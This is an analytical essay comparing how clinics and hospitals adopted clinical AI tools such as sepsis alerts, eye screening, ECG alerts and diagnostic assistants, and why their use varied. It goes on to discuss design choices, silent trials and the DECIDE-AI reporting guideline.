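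In *Dismembering organisation*, Bailey, Pierides and colleagues (2020) report a three-year ethnography of the two hospitals, with 37 days of observation and 49 interviews. The hospitals, which they call Hospital X and Hospital Y, belonged to the same regional network, started their kidney programmes at about the same time in response to the same problems, and had very similar targets.

It is less clear whether the two hospitals had identical software. Bailey and colleagues write at one point that both adopted the national algorithm, and at another that Hospital Y developed its own version, which was meant to miss no cases but gave more false alarms. *Organising new technologies*, a summary on the website of co-author Dean Pierides, describes the algorithm as the same at both. If Hospital Y's version was more sensitive, that would explain part of the difference between the hospitals, but not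 how each organised its staff.

Hospital X had a sophisticated electronic record and its own department for improving care. It connected the alert to the record, which prompted staff to confirm the diagnosis and then guided them through steps such as a urine test and a review of medicines within 24 hours. Hospital Y had no such record system and less experience of improvement projects, so it hired two specialist nurses. They checked every result, told the ward about the real cases and followed up on the patients' care.

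Both hospitals coped well enough with false alarms. In Hospital X, whoever answered the prompt could reject the diagnosis, and in Hospital Y the specialist nurse did so before the ward heard about it. The hospitals differed more when they had no earlier creatinine result for the software to use as a comparison. Someone then had to decide whether to search other providers' records, and searching them could take a long time.

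In Hospital Y, a specialist nurse could judge that an injury was unlikely and take no further action, look for the earlier result, or treat the case as urgent and call for help without waiting for that result. In Hospital X, no particular person was responsible for that decision. The hospital relied on "safety huddles", short meetings held twice a day on each ward, in which staff went through a checklist that now included kidney injury. The huddles worked better on some wards than on others. It was often hard to find someone with the time and knowledge to lead them, and where they went badly, staff might discuss kidney injury without acting promptly.

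Cases the software missed raised the same difficulty. Hospital X expected about 40 possible injuries among 200 blood samples a day. It could time how quickly staff responded to each alert, but the software produced no alert for a missed patient, so a manager who looked only at response times would not have seen the missed cases.

| | Duke's emergency department | Hospital X | Hospital Y |
|---|---|---|---|
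| Who sees the alert first | A rapid response nurse | Ward staff using the patient's record | One of two specialist nurses |
| Who can dismiss it | The emergency doctor | Whoever answers the prompt | The specialist nurse |
| Main weakness | Calls interrupt doctors or come late | Nobody in particular looks for missed cases | Everything depends on two people's time |

Bailey and colleagues prefer Hospital Y's arrangement because a person with the right knowledge considered each alert before it spread through the hospital. Their argument about responsibility is convincing. But they did not set out to report patient outcomes, so we don't know whether Hospital Y treated kidney injury better. They also spent only 9 of their 37 observation days there, mostly following the two nurses, who would naturally see the value of their own work.

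If Hospital Y's two nurses each worked 37.5 hours a week and never overlapped, they would cover 75 of the week's 168 hours. Alerts at other times would have to wait or go to staff without their training, whereas the prompts in Hospital X could reach every ward at any hour. More false alarms would also take up more of the nurses' time.

Direct alerts can also work. The BMJ's *Sepsis* (2019) describes a system that warns nurses by pop-up or on a dashboard when vital signs such as temperature or heart rate leave the normal range, and reports that patients' outcomes improved.

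### The dialysis patient

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, recalls disagreeing with the response to a sepsis alert. A few years earlier, an elderly woman had arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged sepsis, and the charge nurse, who was running the shift, told Hart to take her to a room immediately.

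The woman was on dialysis. Standard treatment for sepsis with low blood pressure includes fluid through a vein, but failed kidneys cannot remove the excess, which can collect in the lungs. AI Incident Database's *Report 6873* (2026) records that the alert reportedly prompted "potentially inappropriate" fluids, which a clinician's intervention averted. The database calls the alert only "purportedly" AI-generated. This is one nurse's account of an event some years ago, so it cannot show how often such things happen.

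The magazine also interviewed Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis Health in California, which began using wearable sensors to monitor bone marrow transplant patients in 2023. Beebe found the alerts vague, and they often took nurses away from patients who already worried them. The hospital stopped using the sensors after a year. Her complaint resembles that of the Duke doctor who kept getting calls about blood cultures. Staff learn little from alerts about patients they are already watching, and the alerts add to their work.

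### When overriding an alert protects a patient

The Nevada alert may well have been right. A patient with very low blood pressure might have sepsis even if she is on dialysis, and she would still need urgent care. The mistake would have been to give fluids, the standard treatment, on the basis of the alert alone. A clinician can take the possibility of sepsis seriously and still decide against fluids, but this is harder under a protocol that lets staff only accept or dismiss the alert and the treatment together.

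An override is most likely to protect a patient when the clinician knows something specific that the alert or protocol does not account for, such as that the patient is on dialysis. At Duke, a patient looking fine is a much weaker reason to override, because the model is meant to find people before they look ill. One nurse complained that doctors did not grasp this and declined to treat patients whose vital signs were stable.

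The doctors' doubts were also reasonable. With a positive predictive value of 20%, a doctor who dismissed 100 red cards would be right about 80 patients and wrong about 20. Giving antibiotics and fluids to all 100 would mean treating 80 for a condition they were not about to develop. For most patients with a red card, the sensible course is to look again, repeat a blood test and keep watching, which does little harm if the alert is wrong. Sandhu found that even doctors who did not trust an alert might watch the patient more closely or order tests sooner.

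Whether a justified objection has any effect also depends on the authority of the person making it. At Duke, nurses needed a doctor to clear an alert they thought was wrong, and had little standing to press for action on one they thought was right. One nurse said it would be hard to urge antibiotics on doctors who did not know the nurses or what they did. The specialist nurses in Hospital Y could reject an alert themselves and call for urgent help when the software had found nothing. Hart had to deal with an instruction from the nurse in charge of the shift.

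Fear of blame encourages clinicians to follow alerts, because a clinician who follows a bad alert can at least say that they followed the protocol. Some Duke doctors worried that a patient might sue them if they decided against treatment and sepsis followed. Bailey and colleagues note that Hospital X's records time-stamped each prompt, so an investigator could easily see that a nurse had ignored one but would find it much harder to see that the software had missed a case.

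High agreement with alerts does not prove that staff are using them well. AMA's *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* describes an older study at five hospitals, which covered nearly 32,000 alerts from a tool developed at Johns Hopkins. Clinicians evaluated nearly 90% of the alerts and confirmed 38% as sepsis. If that means 38% of the alerts they evaluated, they confirmed about 10,900 cases. Researchers who later reviewed the records counted 9,805 cases of sepsis. The tool had flagged 82% of these, or about 8,000. On that reading, clinicians confirmed roughly 2,900 more alerts than the researchers' count supported. They may have accepted some false alarms, or they may have recognised sepsis that the researchers' definition left out.

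## Why use differed from clinic to clinic

In all six cases, staff used the tools unevenly or in ways the designers had not planned.

| Tool | Who operates it | Time it adds | What a positive result demands | How use varied | Main workaround |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye screening, Thailand | Nurse | Under 10 minutes as planned; about 12 minutes a patient on a slow connection | A visit to an eye specialist | The software rejected 8% to 39% of images | Warning patients about the journey |
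| ECG alerts, United States | Nobody; the software reads existing ECGs | None to get the result; perhaps half an hour to phone the patient | A heart scan | A quarter of clinicians ordered the scan after at least 64% of alerts | Disregarding the emails |
| AI stethoscopes, Britain | GP or other clinician | 15 seconds to record, plus set-up and typing | A blood test, then possibly a scan | Five of 96 practices made 34% of recordings | None needed, since use was optional |
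| Diagnostic assistant, China | Doctor | At least 6 to 8 minutes if used as designed | Tests or drugs that the clinic might not have | By type of patient and doctor; no figures by clinic | Minimising the window |
| Diagnostic assistant, Kenya | Clinical officer | None to 3.4 minutes | A change to the plan or the notes | Clinics used it in 41% to 81% of visits | Writing up the visit afterwards |
| Hospital alerts, United States and England | Nurses or ward staff | A look through the record and often a phone call | A quick decision about treatment | Hospitals gave the alert to different staff | Reading the record before phoning |

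Researchers measured use differently in almost every case, so a Kenyan clinic's 81% can't be meaningfully compared with a Mayo team's 50%. The cases are more useful for testing explanations. A cause can explain why clinics use the same tool differently only if the cause itself varies between those clinics. For example, the emails at Mayo Clinic went to every team, so they could lower use everywhere but not explain why one team used the tool more than another.

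### How far the cases can be compared

The studies cover few places: eleven clinics in Thailand, six in China and three hospitals for the two hospital alerts. They probably miss some of the worst conditions, because 12 of the 18 Chinese clinics did not take part and the British trial left out practices with poor internet connections. Much of the evidence on motives comes from interviews, some held months after the events, and people tend to give tidier reasons for a decision than they had when they made it.

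Developers were also involved in many of the studies. Google's staff did the Thai fieldwork, Mayo Clinic holds patents on its ECG software, Duke's developers asked for the ethnographer's help, and employees of Penda and OpenAI co-wrote the 2025 Kenyan paper. The makers of the Chinese assistant and the British stethoscope took no part in the research on them, and use of both tools was clearly low. That may be a coincidence, but a clinic expecting a visit from the developer's staff has a reason to keep the tool switched on.

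Reviews cover more places. Zając's *It Takes a Village to Raise Clinical AI* (2024) includes a 2023 review, written with five colleagues, of 25 papers on 23 AI tools for clinicians. Twelve of the tools had reached real clinics. According to assessments in the original papers, staff took up three of the twelve successfully and eight ineffectively, and one had mixed results. The twelve include the Thai, Chinese and Duke systems, so the review is only partly independent of the cases here. Of the other nine, two succeeded.

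### Time, and whose time it was

Lack of time is a very common complaint, and it is convincing in China, where using the assistant as designed would have stretched a visit of two to four minutes to at least ten. The burden was much smaller elsewhere. The Kenyan assistant lengthened the median visit by about a quarter in the 2025 study, and the British stethoscope may have taken up a fifth of an appointment.

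The Kenyan clinicians left fewer warnings unresolved over time, even though they spent those extra minutes. Some of the added time probably went to reading warnings and reconsidering prescriptions, which takes longer than closing a warning. If a tool adds no time, clinicians may not be reading its warnings.

Time also doesn't explain well why clinics with the same tool used it differently. At Penda, the clinics with low use of the button version included a busy one and a much quieter one. At Mayo Clinic, the software produced results without taking any of the clinicians' time, yet half the flagged patients still had no scan. Time better explains which patients clinicians use a tool for. In both China and Kenya, some clinicians saved it for uncommon or unclear cases.

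Who does the extra work and who benefits may matter more. Thai nurses had to retake the photographs, while the software was meant to save specialists' time. Primary care clinicians at Mayo had to follow up ECGs that other people had ordered. Reinmund and colleagues mention an extreme example, a system that compiled patients' medical histories for clinicians. The clinicians rarely received the reports because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

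At Duke and at Hospital Y in England, by contrast, managers made the alerts part of particular nurses' jobs, and those nurses did deal with them. This fits the idea that someone with enough time must be responsible for the extra work. The British GPs fit this idea less well, because they did the extra work for their own patients and had every reason to diagnose them early, yet most practices used the stethoscope little or gave it up.

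### What the patient had to do next

The difficulty of travelling for a referral is the best explanation for some of the differences within Thailand, because clinics with the same software were at different distances from the hospital. Zając cites fieldwork from one clinic there where half the patients declined to join the study because the hospital was far away and inconvenient. There is no comparable figure for a clinic near the hospital, so the size of the effect is unknown. The Indian programme also supports this explanation, since a rejected photograph hardly mattered at hospitals where an ophthalmologist saw every patient anyway.

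A referral does not always put people off. Naye and colleagues include a study of one American clinic that photographed the eyes of patients with diabetes during primary care visits. These patients attended eye appointments more often than the clinic's earlier patients had. The comparison is weak because other things may have changed in the meantime, but it suggests that the same kind of tool can increase visits to the eye doctor where patients can reasonably get there.

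Easy follow-up does not guarantee use either. In Britain, the follow-up was a blood test, which is much easier than a long journey or an expensive scan, but use of the stethoscope still fell.

Naye and colleagues found more consistent benefits for tools that answer a narrow question and lead to a fixed action, such as screening or referral, than for tools that support complicated treatment decisions. The eye software, the ECG alerts and the stethoscope are all of the first kind, but clinics still used them unevenly. This suggests that a clear next step is of limited help if the patient cannot take it or nobody knows who should arrange it.

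### Rooms, equipment and links to the record

In Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet caused trouble, and both varied from clinic to clinic. The lighting had not worsened, but it became a serious problem only when the software began rejecting dark photographs. In China, the clinics lacked the equipment to follow some of the assistant's advice. It could suggest a CT scan, but none of the six clinics had a scanner.

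However, good equipment did not ensure high use. Penda's clinics had their own laboratories and pharmacies, but use still ranged from 41% to 81%. The British practices all had adequate connections, but most used the stethoscope little.

There is little evidence that linking a tool to the record system increases its use, although clinicians at Mayo and in Britain thought it would help. The Chinese assistant opened beside the patient's record, but doctors rarely used it for diagnosis. The Kenyan assistant also drew on the record, yet use differed by 40 percentage points between clinics with the same link.

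The tools in Zając's review provide another rough check, and they do not support the view that a link to the record is the main thing most tools lack. Five of the twelve tools in real clinics showed their results inside the record, and the original authors judged none of the five a success. The other seven used a separate program, a printout or a phone call, and three of them succeeded. This difference is no reason to keep tools out of the record, because if the three successes had fallen at random among the twelve tools, all three would have been in the group of seven about one time in six.

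A link saves typing, which the British GPs had good reason to want, but it does less for a clinician who is missing other information. The doctors in China had to track the pharmacy's stock on handwritten lists, so they would have gained more from a link to that stock.

### Alerts that interrupt

A tool built into the record often interrupts someone's work with an alert that needs a response. In *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues (2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials of AI, 40 of which found a benefit. Among trials of tools that predict risks or support decisions, they found that neutral or limited results clustered among those that delivered their output as an interruptive alert or as an extra risk score that clinicians had to act on.

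In an American trial covering 288,832 clinical interactions, AI software found 4.6 times as many missing diagnoses as standard practice did, but clinicians accepted only 22% of its alerts, and measures of care quality did not improve significantly. In a trial of vaccination prompts, 2.3% of patients completed the course with the AI and 2.2% without it.

This pattern is suggestive but not firm. Ceccarelli and colleagues acknowledge that no trial tested the same tool with and without interruption, and that the five clearest examples all come from American academic hospitals. A Danish trial in their review does show something similar, though. Emergency dispatchers often disregarded software that listened for cardiac arrests, and their recognition rate did not rise significantly. The review also gives inconsistent counts of positive decision-support trials, with 11 of 15 in the results and 10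 of 14 in the discussion.

The way the trials are sorted is also questionable. One of the disappointing trials tested an asthma tool that, according to Naye and colleagues, sent clinicians a report every three months, so constant interruption does not explain its result. One of the successes did rely on messages asking busy clinicians to do something. It used a model to nudge them to talk with seriously ill patients about their care, and documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%.

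The six cases don't support a simple rule against interrupting people. Staff at Duke dismissed most notifications from the old sepsis system, but doctors took the nurses' phone calls, which interrupt more than a pop-up does. The nurses had looked through the patient's record before calling, which may have made the calls worth the interruption, though nobody has tested this directly. Mayo's emails didn't interrupt visits, and many of them had no effect. Penda's clinicians responded differently to the same red pop-ups once managers began coaching them.

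### Responsibility and management

Unclear responsibility caused the most trouble when the result went to someone who was not treating the patient at the time. At Mayo, a family doctor could get an email about an ECG taken in the emergency room. At Hospital X in England, no specific person was responsible for cases the software could not resolve. This also explains some of the variation within the hospital, because its wards had the same alert but some had better meetings for acting on it.

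Unclear responsibility cannot be the general explanation, because use varied widely even among the British GPs and the Kenyan clinical officers, who had the patient in front of them and knew whose decision it was.

Support from managers is the cause with the best evidence. After managers in Kenya began coaching and ranking the clinicians who had the tool, those clinicians left far fewer red warnings unresolved, while the comparison group showed no such change. The other cases are weaker evidence because none has a comparison group for a change in management, but they are consistent with the Kenyan result. British GPs had one training session and were not expected to use the tool, and doctors in China had hardly any training. Zając's review includes a hospital tool for predicting delirium that staff rated well but seldom used, apparently because it had been promoted only modestly within the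 hospital.

Still, the Kenyan clinics shared a head office, yet their use of the button version differed widely. Branch managers may have differed in how hard they pushed clinicians to use it, but the studies don't report this. Pressure from management can also lead clinicians to use a tool just to comply. A Kenyan clinician could clear a red warning by adding a sentence to the notes, and one practitioner in Anhui entered the morning's patients into a decision-support website in the afternoon.

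### Confidence and accuracy

It is harder to tell whether clinicians' trust in a tool leads them to use it, because trust can also result from use. Zając quotes a clinician who expected to read all the data for the first two months and then, in the third, to "look at the [ML] output alone". A survey after six months would find that regular users trusted the software, but it wouldn't show why they started using it.

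Clinicians' opinions of a tool were also a poor predictor of whether they used it. Most of the clinicians interviewed in China said the assistant helped them, but they rarely used it for diagnosis. At Mayo, teams with high and low adherence expressed similar opinions of the tool.

A clinician's role may affect how they use a tool more than their general attitude does. In one study in Zając's review, almost half the nurses found a sepsis warning system helpful, compared with fewer than a fifth of the doctors and other clinicians who received its alerts. Another study found that junior nurses were more open to a tool's recommendations than senior ones. Two clinics with the same workload could therefore use the same tool differently because their mix of staff differs. At Mayo, however, years of experience made no significant difference.

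Clinicians' confidence in their own judgement affects whether they use decision support during a visit. Kenyan clinicians often skipped the assistant when a case looked familiar and used it when the case looked unfamiliar. But Naye and colleagues cite research that found clinicians were less likely to consult decision support as decisions became more demanding. Both findings may be right, since clinicians have more reason to ask for help with a difficult case but less attention to spare for reading the answer.

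Accuracy cannot explain much of the difference between clinics, because in most of the cases every clinic had the same software. It is also a poor guide to which tools users adopted. About 20% of Duke's red cards were correct, compared with about 22% of the Mayo software's flags among patients who had the scan and about a third of the stethoscope's. Duke's tool did no better than the other two, yet it is the one that users reportedly adopted successfully. In Kenya, reviewers judged about 92% of the red warnings sound, but clinicians fully followed about a fifth of them.

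Two clinicians can have different experiences of the same accurate tool. At Mayo, 22% of flags were correct, so a clinician who scanned four flagged patients would have had a 37% chance of finding no weak hearts. That clinician might reasonably conclude that the alerts were useless, while a colleague who had found two would trust them.

How accurate a tool needs to be also depends on its job. Zając and colleagues found that clinicians who used a tool to think through one patient's case cared more about explanations than about perfect predictions. When a tool ranked many patients by urgency, false alarms mattered more, because each one created work. Zając later observed and interviewed people who take and read chest X-rays in Denmark and Kenya, and concluded that an AI tool's threshold and functions should vary with the type of clinic, the user's expertise and the patient. This later study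 explored what clinicians would want from such a tool, so it doesn't show how they would use one.

A better tool can raise detection when people use it. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart muscle disease in a Nigerian trial, compared with routine obstetric care. The device was very accurate in those patients. But the British result probably has as much to do with use as with the quality of the tool, since GPs examined fewer than 2% of the patients registered with their practices.

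### What the workarounds were for

Staff departed from the plan for four main reasons, and a usage log would record each kind of departure differently.

| Purpose | Example | What the log would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Protect a patient from harm or cost | Thai nurses warned patients that a referral meant a long journey | Nothing, if the patient then declined |
| Save time | Kenyan clinicians wrote up visits afterwards | Ordinary use, but too late to help |
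| Supply what the tool lacked | Duke nurses read the patient's record before phoning | At most a delay before the call |
| Avoid the tool | Chinese doctors minimised the window | An open program, which looks like use |

These categories describe motives, which an observer often has to guess, and some acts have more than one motive. A Thai nurse who brightened a rejected photograph may have wanted both to spare the patient a trip and to keep the queue moving. A well-meant act can still be unsafe, and avoiding a tool is sometimes the right decision, as when a Mayo clinician ignored a heart alert for a patient with end-stage liver failure.

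The most informative workarounds are probably those that supply something the tool lacks. The Chinese doctors' lists of drugs in stock and the Duke nurses' reading of the record show fairly precisely what was missing. Such workarounds also make a tool look better than it is. If Duke had judged the software by how doctors responded to the calls, it would also have been judging the nurses' preparation.

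### Good for the patient, bad for the data

The Thai nurses' warnings could help a patient but also damage the study. A patient who was going to refuse the journey anyway lost little by staying out, and may have avoided a worrying referral. But the researchers then had data only on the people who took part.

Suppose a clinic has 100 patients over 60 and 100 younger ones, and the software rejects photographs at the rates found in India, 32.5% for the older group and 14.9% for the younger. It would reject about 24% overall. If half the older patients stayed away because the hospital was hard for them to reach, the rate among the remaining 150 would drop to about 21%. The clinic would appear to have become better at taking photographs, even though its software and camera were the same. Some of the patients who stayed away may also have serious disease that neither the study nor the clinic would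 find.

British GPs caused a similar problem by using the stethoscope on the patients who worried them most. This was good medicine, but it meant that the examined group was probably sicker than the comparison group.

Staff can also change the data by recording it more carefully. Zając's review describes nurses who took great care over their notes because a model would use them to predict falls. Better notes are good for patients, but if the model was trained on older, patchier notes, its scores may change even though the patients' risk has not. In the Kenyan study, fuller notes could similarly make care look better to the reviewers than it was.

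### Three rival explanations

Researchers have blamed this kind of trouble on designers who do not understand clinical work, or on software that is too rigid for that work even when designers understand it. Reinmund and colleagues consider both explanations incomplete because problems can also arise when staff adapt a tool to local circumstances. All three factors were present in Thailand, where the developers had trained the software on high-quality images, the software could not read dark images as a specialist could, and nurses changed who entered the study.

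When a clinic has stopped using a tool, its manager has to decide which explanation is most likely. The tool may fit the work badly, the staff may lack trust or training, or the advice may not be worth having. Each explanation leads to different predictions.

If poor fit is the problem, use should rise when the timing or format of the advice changes but its content stays the same. The closest evidence comes from Anhui, where a few practitioners reported using a one-page sheet more often than the website it replaced. Each clinician should also use a badly fitting tool more on quiet days than on busy ones. This would be easy to check in usage logs, but none of the six cases includes that comparison.

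If trust or training is the problem, coaching should raise use while the software and the workload stay the same. The Kenyan case comes closest to testing this, but Penda's coaches also told clinicians to type during the visit and wait for the software's check before sending the patient on. This improved how the software fit into the visit as well as the training, so even the best-documented case doesn't separate the effects of training from those of fit.

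If clinicians ignore a tool's advice because the tool is weak, most of the ignored advice should turn out to be wrong or useless. An independent panel can check this by reviewing a random sample of it. In Kenya, this explanation is unlikely because reviewers thought highly of the red warnings. It remains possible in China, where nobody tested the assistant's accuracy. To test it at Mayo, researchers would have needed to scan some of the 349 flagged patients whose clinicians had not ordered a scan.

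The main cause may differ from place to place. In rural China, it seems most likely to be poor fit, because visits were short and the clinics could not follow much of the advice. The case that training and management made the difference is strongest in Kenya. In Britain, the extra steps and staff not being expected to use the tool may both have mattered, but the trial did not vary them separately.

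Few studies collect the data needed to explain why use differs from clinic to clinic. In *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026) examined 275 publications on AI in health care and recorded measures of workflow or process in only 13. They selected the publications largely by keyword rules, so the share in the whole literature may differ.

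## How to design and evaluate tools whose use will vary

Designers cannot make every clinic use a tool the same way, but they can decide in advance what happens when a photograph is too dark or the doctor who ordered a test has gone home. Most of these decisions have reasonable arguments on each side, and the better choice often depends on the clinic.

### When the software cannot grade a photograph

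A strict quality threshold protects patients from wrong results but leaves more of them with no result. The consequences depend on whether patients will travel. In the invented example from the Thai case, 200 patients have poor photographs, which the software would read correctly 80% of the time. Suppose that 20 of these patients have the disease. If the clinic refers all 200 and everybody goes, the hospital finds all 20 cases. If the software grades the photographs instead, it flags 16 of the ill patients and 36 of the healthy ones, so 52 people travel and 4 cases are missed. The strict threshold therefore requires 148 more journeys to find 4 more cases, or 37 journeys for each.

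Referring every patient with a poor photograph may be reasonable where the hospital is across the road. But if only half of the referred patients go, referring everybody finds just 10 cases. A patient who is told that the software detected signs of disease has more reason to travel than one who is told that the picture was too dark. If five in eight of the flagged patients went, grading the poor photographs would also find 10 cases, with about 33 journeys instead of 100. Before setting the threshold, a developer should find out how many patients at each kind of clinic keep their hospital appointments.

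A clinic can also retake the photograph, or send it to a specialist as the amended Thai protocol did. Google's researchers also had the idea of training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. This would prevent many unnecessary journeys if the nurses are good at it, but the Thai nurses varied in how well they could read the photographs. Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor whose company makes a similar tool, told the magazine that AI should fit into a process in which people discuss uncertainty instead of rejecting it.

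A health service should choose an option before the first patient arrives. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of software that reads brain scans, also recommends deciding in advance how to review unusable scans and uncertain results.

### What the software needs to know

More information about the patient should produce better advice, but only if someone enters it. The doctors in Pinggu skipped most of the 50 screening questions, which made the suggestions worse. Making the questions compulsory would not have solved the problem, because a doctor in a hurry can click "Not applicable" on every page. But three typed words give the software very little to work with.

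A developer could test the software on the short notes doctors actually write, then add questions one at a time and keep only those that noticeably improve the advice. The software could also ask a question only when the answer might change its suggestion. Both take more work to build than a fixed questionnaire, but the developer does that work once, while doctors answer the questions 75 times a day.

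Some users gain little from extra accuracy. Peek and colleagues describe a review of AI in pathology, the study of tissue samples, which concluded that tools for specialist centres should aim to reduce workload rather than increase accuracy. Specialists are already good at the diagnosis and are short of time.

It is harder to decide whether the software should also take into account the clinic's stock and referral options. Advice to prescribe a drug that the pharmacy does not have wastes the doctor's time, and the handwritten lists in Pinggu show how much doctors wanted that information. But stock changes weekly, and if the link to the pharmacy breaks, the software may leave out a drug that is on the shelf without the doctor having any reason to suspect it.

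If the software stops suggesting CT scans because the clinic has no scanner, an inexperienced doctor may not realise that the patient needs one. It seems better to show the medically preferred option first, marked as unavailable, with the nearest place that offers it, and then the best local alternative. The health service would also learn from the records how often its clinics needed something they lacked.

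### Who gets the result, and when

A result should reach someone who can act on it while the decision is still open. This is hard to arrange for a test that nobody requested. Mayo's researchers could have sent each ECG result to the clinician who ordered the recording and knew the reason for it. But an emergency doctor may never see the patient again, whereas the family doctor probably will. If both receive the result, each may assume that the other is dealing with it.

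Before launch, a health service could name one clinician responsible for each kind of result, and pass the result to a second person if the first has not responded within, say, a week. Dedicated nurses, as at Duke, are more expensive and make most sense when a delay of hours matters. For less urgent results, advice is harder to forget if it appears automatically, as Penda found, but it has to appear before the patient leaves with a prescription.

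One of the most impressive results in the trials Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed came from a tool built into clinical work. In an American trial of 6,848 pneumonia patients, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with the tool. It is unclear how much of that benefit came from how the tool delivered its advice.

### How much a clinic may change

Local changes made several of the tools workable. The researchers in Thailand rewrote the referral rule, and nurses at Duke worked out how to phone doctors without offending them. If a developer forbids such changes, staff will probably make them anyway and not tell the developer.

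The case for standard use is that safety evidence applies only to what the researchers tested. If a clinic loosens the quality threshold, it changes the software's sensitivity, and the published figure no longer applies to its patients. Similarly, if Duke's patients benefited mainly because nurses checked that antibiotics arrived on time, a hospital that buys the software without hiring the nurses would miss most of the benefit. If every clinic has its own version, no one can pool the results, so a dangerous fault in one version may go unnoticed for years.

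These positions can be reconciled by allowing different changes at different stages. The purpose of an early study with few patients is to try changes. In a large trial, the tool and the steps around it should mostly stay fixed. After release, a developer can give clinics a list of permitted changes, with tested limits for each. For example, a clinic might be allowed to choose any quality threshold between two tested values and to decide who phones the patient, but not to brighten rejected photographs until somebody has checked how that affects the readings.

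The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already accepts something similar for changes that manufacturers make. Its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, such a plan describes which modifications the company will make to an AI device and how it will assess them. No equivalent exists for changes that clinics make, although the six cases suggest that these matter at least as much.

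### Watching the work before building anything

Many of these choices are easier after someone has spent time in the clinic. Beede and colleagues recommend such fieldwork both before and during a study of accuracy. Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, did fieldwork before anyone had built a tool, to decide whether AI would be useful.

One field study examined the small unit that sends critical care teams to emergencies across Wales by air and road. Two people, usually a clinician and an experienced allocator, work 12-hour shifts monitoring a list of nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and send a team to about 15 incidents. The researcher attended meetings and training days, learned the unit's jargon, and then observed several shifts, taking notes by hand.

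Wilson and colleagues identified three decisions between call and dispatch and concluded that the first was the most promising place for AI to help unobtrusively. They also found that the two staff communicated mostly with each other, and that much of this was unprompted updates, which a designer could easily have overlooked. Software that advised only one of them, or kept both reading a screen, might speed up a decision but cut off the conversation that kept them informed.

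Three of the five authors work for the dispatch service, which gave them good access but also a stake in the result. Nobody has yet tested a tool based on their findings, so the evidence that such fieldwork helps is still indirect. But it costs little compared with installing a tool and then discovering that doctors have already made up their minds by the time its advice appears.

### Running the tool silently

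In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the software analyses new patients as they arrive, but clinicians do not see its results. The patients get their usual care, and researchers later compare the results with what happened.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which this prevented a serious failure. The researchers had built a model that reads ultrasound images of babies with swollen kidneys and predicts which babies will need surgery for a blockage. On images held back from the original data, it had an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who does not, so 0.50 is no better than chance. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients at the children's hospital, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold,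 the model flagged every kidney, healthy or not.

The main cause of the model's poor performance on the new patients was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85. They had first suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61) and more of their blocked kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The researchers later retrained the model on both sets of patients and tested it silently on a third, where its AUROC was 0.91 or 0.92, depending on the version.

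A doctor would hardly have noticed the difference between the two formats. Clinics therefore have strong reason to test a tool locally, even when its published results are excellent, and to repeat the test when they buy a new camera or change how they store images. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the lack of local evidence on performance, fairness and safety as a major gap.

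Silent testing would have uncovered only some of the problems in the six cases. In Thailand, nurses were already taking photographs, so researchers could have measured each clinic's rejection rate before any patient had to travel. In Pinggu, they could have run the assistant on doctors' actual notes. At Mayo, they could have counted how many flagged patients had heart disease their clinicians already knew about. But silent testing would not have revealed that Thai nurses would discourage patients from taking part, or that Mayo clinicians would dread phoning someone who felt well to suggest a heart scan.

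*High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same distinction for software that reads tissue samples. Silent use can test whether the software works on incoming cases and how fast it runs, but it cannot directly show that the software will reduce pathologists' work. Kwong and colleagues did measure how quickly people with no training could get an answer from their application, which was less than a minute, and they surveyed families about it. But *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such tests published between 2015 and 2025, in which researchers overwhelmingly reported technical measures such as AUROC and paid relatively little attention to how people would use the software.

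There are no formal guidelines for silent trials yet. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some of the trials measured things that were not clinically useful. The international project CANAIRI is writing guidance, and its leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to be mandatory.

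In the British health service, a silent trial can already provide evidence for a formal safety process. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* reports that researchers first ran chest X-ray software in shadow mode. They used the results to configure the software and to prepare a safety case, a written argument that the hospital can use it at acceptable risk.

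### The DECIDE-AI guideline

Once clinicians can see a tool's results, patients' care may change, so researchers need to report much more than accuracy. DECIDE-AI is a checklist for the first small studies in which a tool affects real decisions. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries (*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, 2022). It has 17 items specific to AI, divided into 28 parts, and 10 that would suit almost any study.

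Several of the AI items cover exactly what was missing from the field cases. Researchers should report:

- how they chose and trained the users, as well as the patients
- how often people used the tool, and whether they used it as intended
- any significant change that the tool caused in the workflow
- how often users disagreed with it, and why
- every change to the tool during the study, with the date and the reason
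- how users' performance changed with experience

After some debate, the experts decided to count clinicians as participants in the study, because the result depends on their experience as well as on the patients. They made comparison groups optional, since an early study is usually too small to prove a benefit. They also accepted changes to the tool during an early study if researchers make them safely and report them openly, although some people think no unplanned change should be allowed during a comparative trial. They left trust off the list, despite its importance, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

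DECIDE-AI covers what researchers report rather than how they conduct the study, so a poor study can still follow it perfectly. For example, researchers can satisfy the item on learning curves by writing that they did not examine them and explaining why. Even that would be useful, because readers often cannot tell whether everyone followed the protocol or nobody checked.

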